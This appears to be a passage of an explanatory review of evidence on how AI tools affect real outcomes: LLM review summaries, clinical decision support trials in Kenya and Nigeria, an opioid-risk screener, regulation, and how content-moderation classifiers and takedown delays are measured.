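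In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, 70 people read either product reviews or LLM summaries of them. Those who read a summary were 32% more likely to buy the product, according to the university's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had looked for extreme changes of tone, such as negative reviews that became positive. Such changes are not typical. In the Amazon reviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, GPT-3.5 made the tone more positive in 7.9% of cases and more negative in 8.1%. Because the two shifts were about equally common, their effects on sales might largely cancel out across a whole shop, though individual buyers would still be misled. The experiment shows that a change of tone can alter a choice, but not how much summaries alter choices overall.

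The order of information in a summary and what it leaves out can also change choices. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found this with shoppers, and Lee, Lee and colleagues found it with language models that read company reports.

A summary can mislead by faithfully representing unreliable sources. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Fake reviews resemble one another, so a summariser that looks for common themes picks up the ones they share. A factuality check that compared such a summary with the reviews would find plenty of support for it.

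There is much less evidence about medical decisions. The Scout trial and the scribe trials in the table did not test whether the next clinician to read a note treated the patient differently. UCLA has registered a trial with 284 physicians of a tool that summarises patients' charts, but the trial's main outcome is how demanding the physicians find their work (UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*).

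### A measurement plan for a discharge-summary tool

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over their care. To evaluate a tool that drafts these summaries, a hospital could randomly give some doctors the tool while others write their own summaries over the same months. It should compare every discharge, even when a doctor ignores the draft, as the Stanford physicians did in 43% of cases. Four measures would cover the steps from the draft to the patient, and any one alone can mislead.

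| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing time** | Software logs of all the time spent on the summary, including checking the record | Doctors can save the most time by signing drafts without reading them |
| **Serious omissions** | An audit of randomly chosen signed summaries from both groups | A very long summary may omit nothing but bury what matters |
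| **The next clinician's decision** | The family doctor's records for the 14 days after discharge | A good decision may be due to a phone call or a well-informed patient |
| **Readmission** | Records from all nearby hospitals for 30 days | Most readmissions have nothing to do with the summary, and patients who die cannot return |

For the audit, two clinicians should read the full record and agree on a list of what the next doctor needs to know, such as new drugs, stopped drugs and pending tests. They should then read the signed summary for the first time, without knowing whether the tool drafted it. Agreeing on the list first reduces the disagreement about omissions that Moramarco and colleagues found. The hospital should also keep the original drafts and compare them with the signed versions to see how many omissions doctors correct.

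If 10% of handwritten summaries and 15% of those drafted by the tool have a serious omission, the hospital needs to audit about 680 summaries from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more summaries if those by the same doctor tend to have similar faults.

Auditors can use the same list to judge the next clinician's decisions, for example by checking whether the family doctor ordered the blood test or restarted a drug that the hospital had stopped. They must compare each decision with the full record, because a doctor who follows a misleading summary has still made the wrong decision. If the hospital cannot see family doctors' records, it can randomly assign summaries to family doctors and ask what they would do, although this is only a task-based test.

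Readmission matters most to patients, but it is the least sensitive of the four measures. Suppose the tool causes an extra serious omission for 5% of patients, and one in ten of those patients returns to hospital as a result. A readmission rate of 15% would rise to 15.5%, and detecting that increase would take about 81,000 patients in each group. A hospital with a few thousand discharges should still track readmissions in case something goes badly wrong, but it should not treat an unchanged rate as evidence that the tool is safe.

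The next clinician's decision is the best primary outcome, because a discharge summary is meant to inform that decision. The hospital should set a limit on serious omissions before the trial starts, and count the time saved as a benefit only if the tool stays within that limit.

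## Clinical decision support: better notes and unchanged patient outcomes

*Clinical decision support* is software that advises clinicians while they treat patients. Researchers have evaluated one such tool, AI Consult, at every step from the advice it gives through to patients' health. It runs at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi that handles about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year qualification rather than a medical degree.

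While the clinical officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult sends the text to GPT-4o and displays a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

### Physicians' ratings of errors

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two LLMs also rated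 the records.

The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult in the main study period, which began on 1 March. The 95% intervals for the physicians' ratings are in brackets.

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taking the patient's history** | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| **Ordering tests** | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| **Diagnosis** | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% | 16.4% |
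| **Treatment** | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, which implies that raters found treatment errors in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

Two physicians reading the same record also agreed only a little more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22). Random disagreement would not favour either group, but a preference for fuller notes would favour clinicians with AI Consult, whose notes were typically about 600 characters long by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. Raters saw only the written record, so they could not distinguish a clinician who forgot to ask about a symptom from one who asked and didn't write down the answer. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking,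 may therefore be better record-keeping.

The LLM raters mostly found larger reductions than the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law. Clinicians with AI Consult had revised their notes until one LLM stopped flagging problems, so another LLM might well rate those notes favourably.

How Penda introduced the tool also mattered. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% less common with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software logged alerts without displaying them.

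Patients in the two groups reported little difference in recovery. When Penda telephoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial with independent outcome assessment began in the same network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record software without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

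The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had AI Consult.

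The table lists the results in order, from those about the note to those about the patient. An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with AI Consult.

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Appropriate diagnosis in the note** | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| **Appropriate treatment plan in the note** | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
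| **Correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever** | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| **New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults** | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| **Treatment failure within 14 days** | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| **Hospital admission or death** | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

The first two rows come from expert ratings of 2,000 records. The experts clearly preferred the notes of clinicians with AI Consult, but the trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it examined. The evidence on those decisions is limited because only 315 patients had a fever high enough to count in the antibiotic comparison.

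Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25), while GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, compared with 94 of 4,654), yet the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. This can happen when the two groups come from different mixes of clinics. For example, if an assistant reduced failures by a fifth in each of two clinics, but most of the patients in the AI group attended the clinic where failure is more common, the AI group could still have a higher overall failure rate.

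| | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinic A** | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| **Clinic B** | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| **Both clinics** | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The combined figures make the assistant look harmful even though it helps in both clinics, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. An adjusted analysis avoids this error by comparing patients within each clinic first.

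The Kenyan trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw figures would make AI Consult look worse than it was. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the paper does not discuss the reversal. Differences between clinicians, which the analysis also adjusted for, may have contributed.

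The adjusted result is the better guide because it compares more similar patients, but neither result establishes an effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not independent confirmations because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

If 2.0% of treatments fail without the tool, the interval for the adjusted odds ratio corresponds to a failure rate of 1.1% to 2.2% with it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which would be an odds ratio of 0.49, just outside the interval. The trial is therefore evidence against a halving, but it is compatible with a reduction of a quarter or a slight increase.

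Even the evidence against a large benefit depends somewhat on the analysis. A second statistical model estimated that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. At that rate, GPT-4o would cost about $8 per failure prevented, which would be worthwhile.

### Where the benefit may have been lost

Most of the advice was good. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. It considered 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. (*IyàwóBench* (2026), a test of LLMs on fever cases in Nigeria, cites a less favourable evaluation in 16 Kenyan clinics, which found that 7.8% of an LLM's recommendations were actively harmful.)

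Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians completely ignored only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. For example, a clinician might measure a child's oxygen level as the alert recommends but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

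A review of alerts cannot show which problems GPT-4o missed. A stronger model might detect some of them, but clinicians could ignore its advice too. The first study suggests that coaching can help, but the trial added no incentives or enforcement. It therefore measured the tool's effect under ordinary conditions rather than its potential effect if clinicians followed its advice closely.

Better decisions may also have had little effect because most patients recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If AI Consult prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 patients, as the first study implies, and one error in 50 leads to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent only 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting that reduction would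 take roughly 150,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The tool could therefore improve ratings without clearly improving outcomes.

Researchers could make a benefit easier to detect by recruiting patients at higher risk. If treatment failed for 8% of patients and the tool reduced this to 6%, a trial would need about 2,500 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. The result would apply only to similar patients, but a missed diagnosis matters most for them.

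Fourteen days may also be too short to detect some benefits, such as preventing a stroke years later by treating high blood pressure. But longer follow-up would be unlikely to reveal this particular benefit, because clinicians with AI Consult did not diagnose or treat more cases of high blood pressure than clinicians without it.

Another possibility is that Penda's care was already good. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But raters in the first study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Perhaps many of those errors were too minor to affect patients.

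The control group may also have benefited from the tool, which would make any benefit look smaller. In the first study, clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid triggering its warnings, and the share of their visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial assigned clinicians to new groups, many in its control group had been using the tool only days earlier and may have kept their new habits.

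A patient's return to the clinic is an imperfect sign of bad treatment. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be dissatisfied when a clinician rightly refuses one. If AI Consult led to more such refusals, more patients could return with symptoms, and the trial would count some of them as treatment failures. The expert panel's review of each event should have reduced this problem, but the panel relied partly on what patients told the research assistants.

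The trial does not show which of these explanations is right. The best documented is that clinicians did not fully use the advice, but there were too few failures to detect a modest benefit even if they had followed every alert.

### Judging a note and judging a patient's care

The favourable ratings in both Kenyan studies came from experts who read records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians who had examined the same patients would agree with such experts. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan for tests and treatment, received comments from an LLM, and revised the plan.

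A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and treated them. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. Neither plan affected the patient's care, so the study measured the quality of plans, not health outcomes. Because a software error kept the plans in the same order during the first few weeks, Abaluck and colleagues used only later visits for the physicians' ratings.

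Health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the LLM's advice, and said in 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. But the share of plans in which the physicians found an error, originally 64%, was only 0.9 percentage points lower after revision, and that difference could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed drug (by 2.5 points) but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

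Academic physicians then reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, along with the on-site physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen patients for whom the on-site physician had reported serious potential harm or a large change between the plans, so these results do not represent all 660. They do allow a comparison of the academic and on-site physicians' judgements on the same cases.

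| | Academic physicians, who read the records | On-site physicians, who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in the share of plans with an error** | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) | −3.6 points (−13 to 6) |
| **Change in the share that risked long-term harm** | −8.4 points (−14 to −3) | −6.5 points (−14 to 1) |
| **Judged the revised plan less harmful** | About 38% | About 34% |
| **Judged the original plan less harmful** | About 13% | About 41% |

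The two groups differed most on which plan was better. Their estimates of the change in long-term harm were close, but only the academic physicians' result was clearly different from zero.

Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The LLM often prompted health workers to address it, and the academic physicians, who had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, gave the revised plans more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. But the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the drugs. In their instructions to the LLM, the clinics described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart trouble. The two groups could therefore have disagreed about the purpose of the visit even if they agreed on the facts.

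Someone who reads only the records also cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Suppose a patient has had a cough for a month and has lost weight, but the health worker asks only about the cough. The note describes a simple cough and recommends rest and fluids. An LLM might add advice about when to return, which would make the plan more thorough and still fit the note. A physician who asks about weight loss would suspect tuberculosis and consider the plan inadequate with or without that advice.

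LLMs are especially likely to widen this gap because they read and improve the same text that the reviewer later judges. A note can become more complete without any change in what the clinician does for the patient. Note ratings still have some value, since some notes improve because clinicians think of a diagnosis they would have missed. But researchers cannot distinguish this from better writing unless they also examine the patient or record their treatment.

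Abaluck and colleagues used laboratory tests as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. With the LLM's advice, health workers ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for patients who had no relevant symptoms or tested negative, but 23 more such tests for anaemia and 13 more for urinary infections. The additional tests identified one more case of anaemia and one more urinary infection, while the health workers missed one more case of malaria. The advice changed which unnecessary tests they ordered and did little to help them find illness.

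The tests also show that the on-site physicians were an imperfect standard. They ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who had the condition. A plan that resembles the physician's is therefore not necessarily good. The study is most convincing where the physicians' ratings and the laboratory results agree.

### How people use good advice

Users of an LLM have to recognise which of its suggestions are worth following. In the Nigerian study, the LLM recommended nearly four changes per patient, and about 53% of them would have made the health worker's plan more like the physician's. Of the changes that health workers adopted, 58% did so, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

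Members of the public did little better in the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues. The models suggested an average of 2.2 medical conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People then listed conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant. The models' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

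The participants also had to decide what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. Choosing the right care matters more for health than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time can benefit without knowing what is wrong.

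Earlier experiments with physicians found a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the 95% interval for the adjusted difference as 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

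A second trial had a better result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it (43.7%). The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

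The scoring may have favoured GPT-4's style. Longer answers tended to earn more points, and graders did not deduct points for wrong statements. When the researchers adjusted for length, the estimated benefit fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 but remained statistically significant. Ratings of potential severe harm were almost identical in the two groups.

A current model would probably score higher alone, but it is harder to predict how physicians using it would score. The second trial shows that people can benefit from a model's advice, but the studies used different tasks and scoring, so they do not show why their results differed. Neither trial with physicians involved a real consultation, in which the doctor must also decide what to ask and which facts to enter into the model.

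### A screening tool and hospital readmissions

The best candidate for a language system that improved patient outcomes reads hospital notes to identify people who may be misusing opioids. It uses a neural network to classify text, not to generate it. *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the system at the University of Wisconsin's hospital. A journal published the study as *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (2025). When a doctor opened a high-risk patient's record, an alert recommended a consultation with an addiction specialist.

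The researchers compared eight months with the system in 2023 with the same months of the two previous years. The proportion of hospital stays with an addiction consultation was similar (1.51% with the system and 1.35% before). But among patients who had a consultation, readmissions within 30 days fell from 13.7% to 7.9% (adjusted odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.30 to 0.91).

The system probably did not cause most of this fall. Only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 came directly from an alert. At the earlier readmission rate, about five of those 34 patients would have returned to hospital. Preventing all five readmissions would account for less than a third of the 15.6 that Afshar and colleagues estimate the hospital avoided. The alerts might have had a larger effect if they also reminded doctors to request consultations in the usual way, but doctors dismissed about nine in ten alerts without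 giving a reason.

The fall in readmissions could instead reflect a change in who received consultations, or an improvement in care unrelated to the software, which is a possibility in any before-and-after study. Comparing only people who had a consultation makes the problem worse. The readmission rate for all patients did not change (odds ratio 1.00). This does not rule out a benefit, because so few patients had consultations that 16 fewer readmissions would barely change the hospital's overall rate.

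The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment* reports 47% lower odds of readmission for patients whom the AI had identified and who then had a consultation. But in the 2024 version of the study, the figure compares everyone who had a consultation in each period, including the large majority whose consultation was not prompted by an alert. A hospital could test the system properly by randomising wards or doctors to receive the alerts and comparing all high-risk patients, whether or not they had a consultation.

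### What regulators require

Regulators do not generally require proof that decision support improves patients' health. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial still needed approval from ethics committees, which protect participants but do not decide whether a product can be sold.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption covers software that advises health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets them check the basis for each recommendation themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the conditions in the law still concern what the software does and who uses it. Developers of exempt software do not have to show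 the FDA that it is accurate or improves outcomes.

If software does count as a device, its developer can often get FDA clearance by showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. Evidence of accuracy on stored cases may be enough. The FDA asks for more evidence, which can include clinical studies, for new types of device and those with the highest risks, but it has no general rule that decision support must reduce illness or death.

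The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires developers to demonstrate a clinical benefit, which can be better diagnosis or patient management as well as better health. A developer may therefore be able to satisfy the regulation with evidence about clinicians' decisions. Health services that want evidence about patients' outcomes have to either ask for it when they buy a tool or run a trial themselves.

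## Content moderation: from classifier accuracy to exposure and behaviour

A moderation filter can remove a post before any person has looked at it, so its mistakes take effect immediately, whereas a clinician can overrule a wrong alert. Nearly all the posts the filter checks are permitted, so there are many it could remove wrongly.

### Base rates and false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules. A filter removes 90% of these posts (its recall) and 1% of permitted posts (its false-positive rate). Out of a million posts, 1,000 break the rules, and the filter removes 900 of them. It also removes 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted posts. Only 900 of its 10,890 removals are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

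The share of posts that break the rules is the *base rate*. In general:

Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same filter would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the posts break the rules. To reach even 90% precision on the platform with the same recall, it could wrongly flag only 100 of the 999,000 permitted posts, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A small test set cannot confirm a rate that low, because the developers would expect only one false alarm in 10,000 permitted posts.

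### Hate-speech detection on ordinary tweets

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on a random sample of all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

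The researchers ran publicly available classifiers and two small LLMs on these tweets, on existing academic datasets, and on HateCheck, a collection of test cases for known difficulties. They scored each model by *average precision*, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The scores averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table shows the classifier that did best on the random tweets in each language.

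| Language | Average precision on academic datasets | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| **Spanish** | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| **German** | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| **Portuguese** | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| **Indonesian** | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| **Arabic** | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| **English** | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| **Turkish** | 31.4% | 6.5% |

Part of the fall comes from the base rate. A classifier that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets. In English that share was 0.4%, so a score of 10.1% is about 25 times the chance level. But the low score is still the relevant one, because a platform has to work with the real base rate.

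The classifiers also mistook offensive tweets for hate speech. Offensive tweets, which are insulting or obscene but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group, were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones. They made up almost a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifiers rated most hateful. Other false positives only mentioned hate speech, such as one asking who had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

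The best scores averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three, although English did no better than Arabic. Scores also varied among English-speaking countries, where the best was 42.9% for India and 12.3% for the United States. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no clear relation to the scores. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, which is common in American tweets. They covered religious hate better, which made up 41% of the hate in India. Individual scores are uncertain because the samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India.

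Results also depend on how hate is defined. *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups, which made up 66% of the hate in German. A platform whose rules do not protect political groups would get different results from the same classifiers.

Human reviewers can correct false alarms, but the workload is large. Even with the best classifiers, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English, that is 5.1 million tweets a day. If they reviewed only 1%, they would catch 20–40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries. Platforms can probably do better, because these classifiers date from 2024 or earlier and platforms also have private models, user reports and records of past behaviour. However, hateful tweets are rare, which limits the precision of platforms' systems too.

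### Measures closer to harm

Precision and recall describe a classifier's decisions about posts. Several other measures more closely reflect what happens to the people who read and write those posts.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevalence by views** | The share of all views that are of rule-breaking content | It changes when the platform changes its rules or its labelling |
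| **Views before removal** | How often people saw a post before the platform removed it | It leaves out posts that the platform never finds |
| **Wrongful removals** | Permitted posts that the platform removed | The share depends on what the platform divides by |
| **Successful appeals** | Removed posts that the platform restores after a complaint | Many people never appeal |
| **Repeat violations** | Later rule-breaking by the same person | Users may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better |

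The rate of wrongful removals can look alarming or trivial depending on the denominator. In the example above, 92% of the filter's removals are wrong, but it removes only 1% of permitted posts. A platform should publish both figures, along with the total number of wrongful removals.

The share of posts that are harmful can also differ greatly from how often people encounter them. Tonneau and colleagues found hate in fewer than 1% of tweets, but cite a UNESCO survey in which two-thirds of social media users said they often encountered it. They suggest that recommendation algorithms may amplify it. Heavy use could also explain some of the difference, since someone who reads 200 random tweets a day would see 1.4 hateful ones on average. They had no data on views, so they could not tell how much each explanation contributes.

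To estimate prevalence by views, a platform takes a random sample of views and has reviewers label the content. Because violations are rare, the sample has to be large. If the true prevalence is 0.07%, a platform needs about 1.1 million sampled views to estimate it to within 0.005 percentage points (with 95% confidence). It can use fewer if it samples suspicious content more heavily and corrects for this afterwards.

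### How delay affects exposure

In a tally of removals, a post that nobody saw counts the same as one that millions saw. Suppose an abusive post would draw a million views if left up, 20% of them in the first hour and 90% in the first day. Removing it after an hour prevents 800,000 views, while removing it after a day prevents 100,000. Suppose the platform also removes 5,000 posts that would each draw 200 views, but only after a week, when 98% of those views have already happened. Those removals prevent 20,000 views in total. Removing the abusive post after an hour instead of a day prevents an additional 700,000 views, 35 times as many as the 5,000 removals combined.

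Edelson and colleagues, who estimated how much engagement Facebook's removals prevented, call this kind of measure *prevented dissemination*.

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, modelled the way one harmful post leads to others, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Suppose each harmful post directly leads to n more on average, where n is below 1. Those posts lead to n² more, then n³, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is 1/(1 − n). If the platform removes every harmful post after a fixed delay, each one leads to only m others before it disappears, and the total falls to 1/(1 − m). The reduction in harm is therefore:

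Harm reduction = 1 − (1 − n)/(1 − m) = (n − m)/(1 − m)

The formula implies that late removal is more worthwhile for content that spreads more, because each prevented post would have led to more posts of its own. For example, when a post is removed after producing three-quarters of its direct successors, an n of 0.8 gives an m of 0.6, and the expected total falls from 5 posts to 2.5, a reduction of 50%. If n is 0.4, then m is 0.3, and the total falls from 1.67 to 1.43, a reduction of 14%.

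Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets with hashtags that people often associate with harmful content. For 479,051 tweets tagged "climatescam", n was typically 0.75 and the half-life, the time in which a tweet produces half of its direct successors, was typically 7.5 minutes. Removing these tweets after 24 hours would reduce harm by about 29%. The 278,899 tweets tagged "americafirst" spread less, so removing them after 24 hours would reduce harm by only 13%, and a 20% reduction would require removal within 2.2 hours.

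Removal after a day still has an effect despite the half-life of 7.5 minutes because the model assumes that responses tail off slowly, with about 14% of a tweet's direct successors appearing more than 24 hours later. If responses instead halved every 7.5 minutes, removal after a day would have practically no effect. The model also assumes that the platform finds every harmful successor and removes it after the same delay, which is optimistic.

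In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) later compared such models with the delays that platforms report in an EU database of moderation decisions. They estimated that content that platforms classified as illegal in 2024 was removed an average of 6 days after posting on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

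These averages are a poor basis for ranking the platforms, because 92% of YouTube's cases were copyright violations. For hate speech, the estimates were 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. Platforms classified less than 1% of the content they moderated as illegal, rather than as a breach of their own terms, so the delays may not be typical of moderation in general.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how illegal posts spread among 10,006 accounts, using a network of real Twitter followers. Removal cut people's exposure by about 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, and by about 60% when it was one day. Beyond 46 days, removal barely affected how much illegal content was in people's feeds. The 60% is far higher than Schneider and Rizoiu's estimates for 24 hours, partly because removal times vary in the simulation. With an average delay of one day, 22% of illegal posts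 disappear within six hours. The simulation also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts people do not follow. Both models support faster removal, but a platform should not rely on either model's percentages without its own data on views.

Reviewing reported posts faster would solve only part of the problem. Platforms say they usually act within 24 hours of a report, so most of the delay probably occurs before anyone reports or detects the post. Hurrying reviewers can also cause more wrongful removals. Truong and colleagues suggest immediately removing only the obvious cases and limiting the spread of doubtful ones until someone has reviewed them.

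### Facebook comments on either side of a threshold

Removing a post may also change how people behave afterwards. Comparing people whose posts a platform deletes with people whose posts it leaves up cannot isolate this effect, because the two groups already differ. Randomly leaving some threats online would solve that problem but could cause harm.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used a *regression discontinuity* design to estimate how deleting comments affects users' later behaviour. Facebook gives each comment a score for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement, and usually deletes it if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.90, comments scoring 0.899 and 0.901 would be almost the same, but Facebook would be much more likely to delete the second. Which side of the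 threshold such a comment falls on is close to chance, so they compared the two sides, looking for a sudden jump in later behaviour at the threshold.

The threshold does not decide every case. Facebook may delete a comment below it after a user reports it, or spare one above it for some other reason. The researchers therefore used a *fuzzy* version of the design:

Effect of deletion = jump in later violations / jump in the share of comments deleted

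Suppose Facebook deletes 20% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, and people whose comments fall just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations on average in the following week than people whose comments fall just below it. Crossing the threshold raises the deletion rate by 50 percentage points, so the effect of a deletion is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 fewer violations.

The study covered 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adults in the US between June and August 2022. In the table, "violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A short thread had at most 20 comments before the comment in question.

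| Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **First-time offenders: violations in 7 days** | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| **First-time offenders: posts and comments in 7 days** | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| **First-time offenders: violations in 28 days** | – | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| **First-time offenders: posts and comments in 28 days** | – | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |
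| **Short threads: later violations by anyone** | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| **Short threads: later violations by other people** | – | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |

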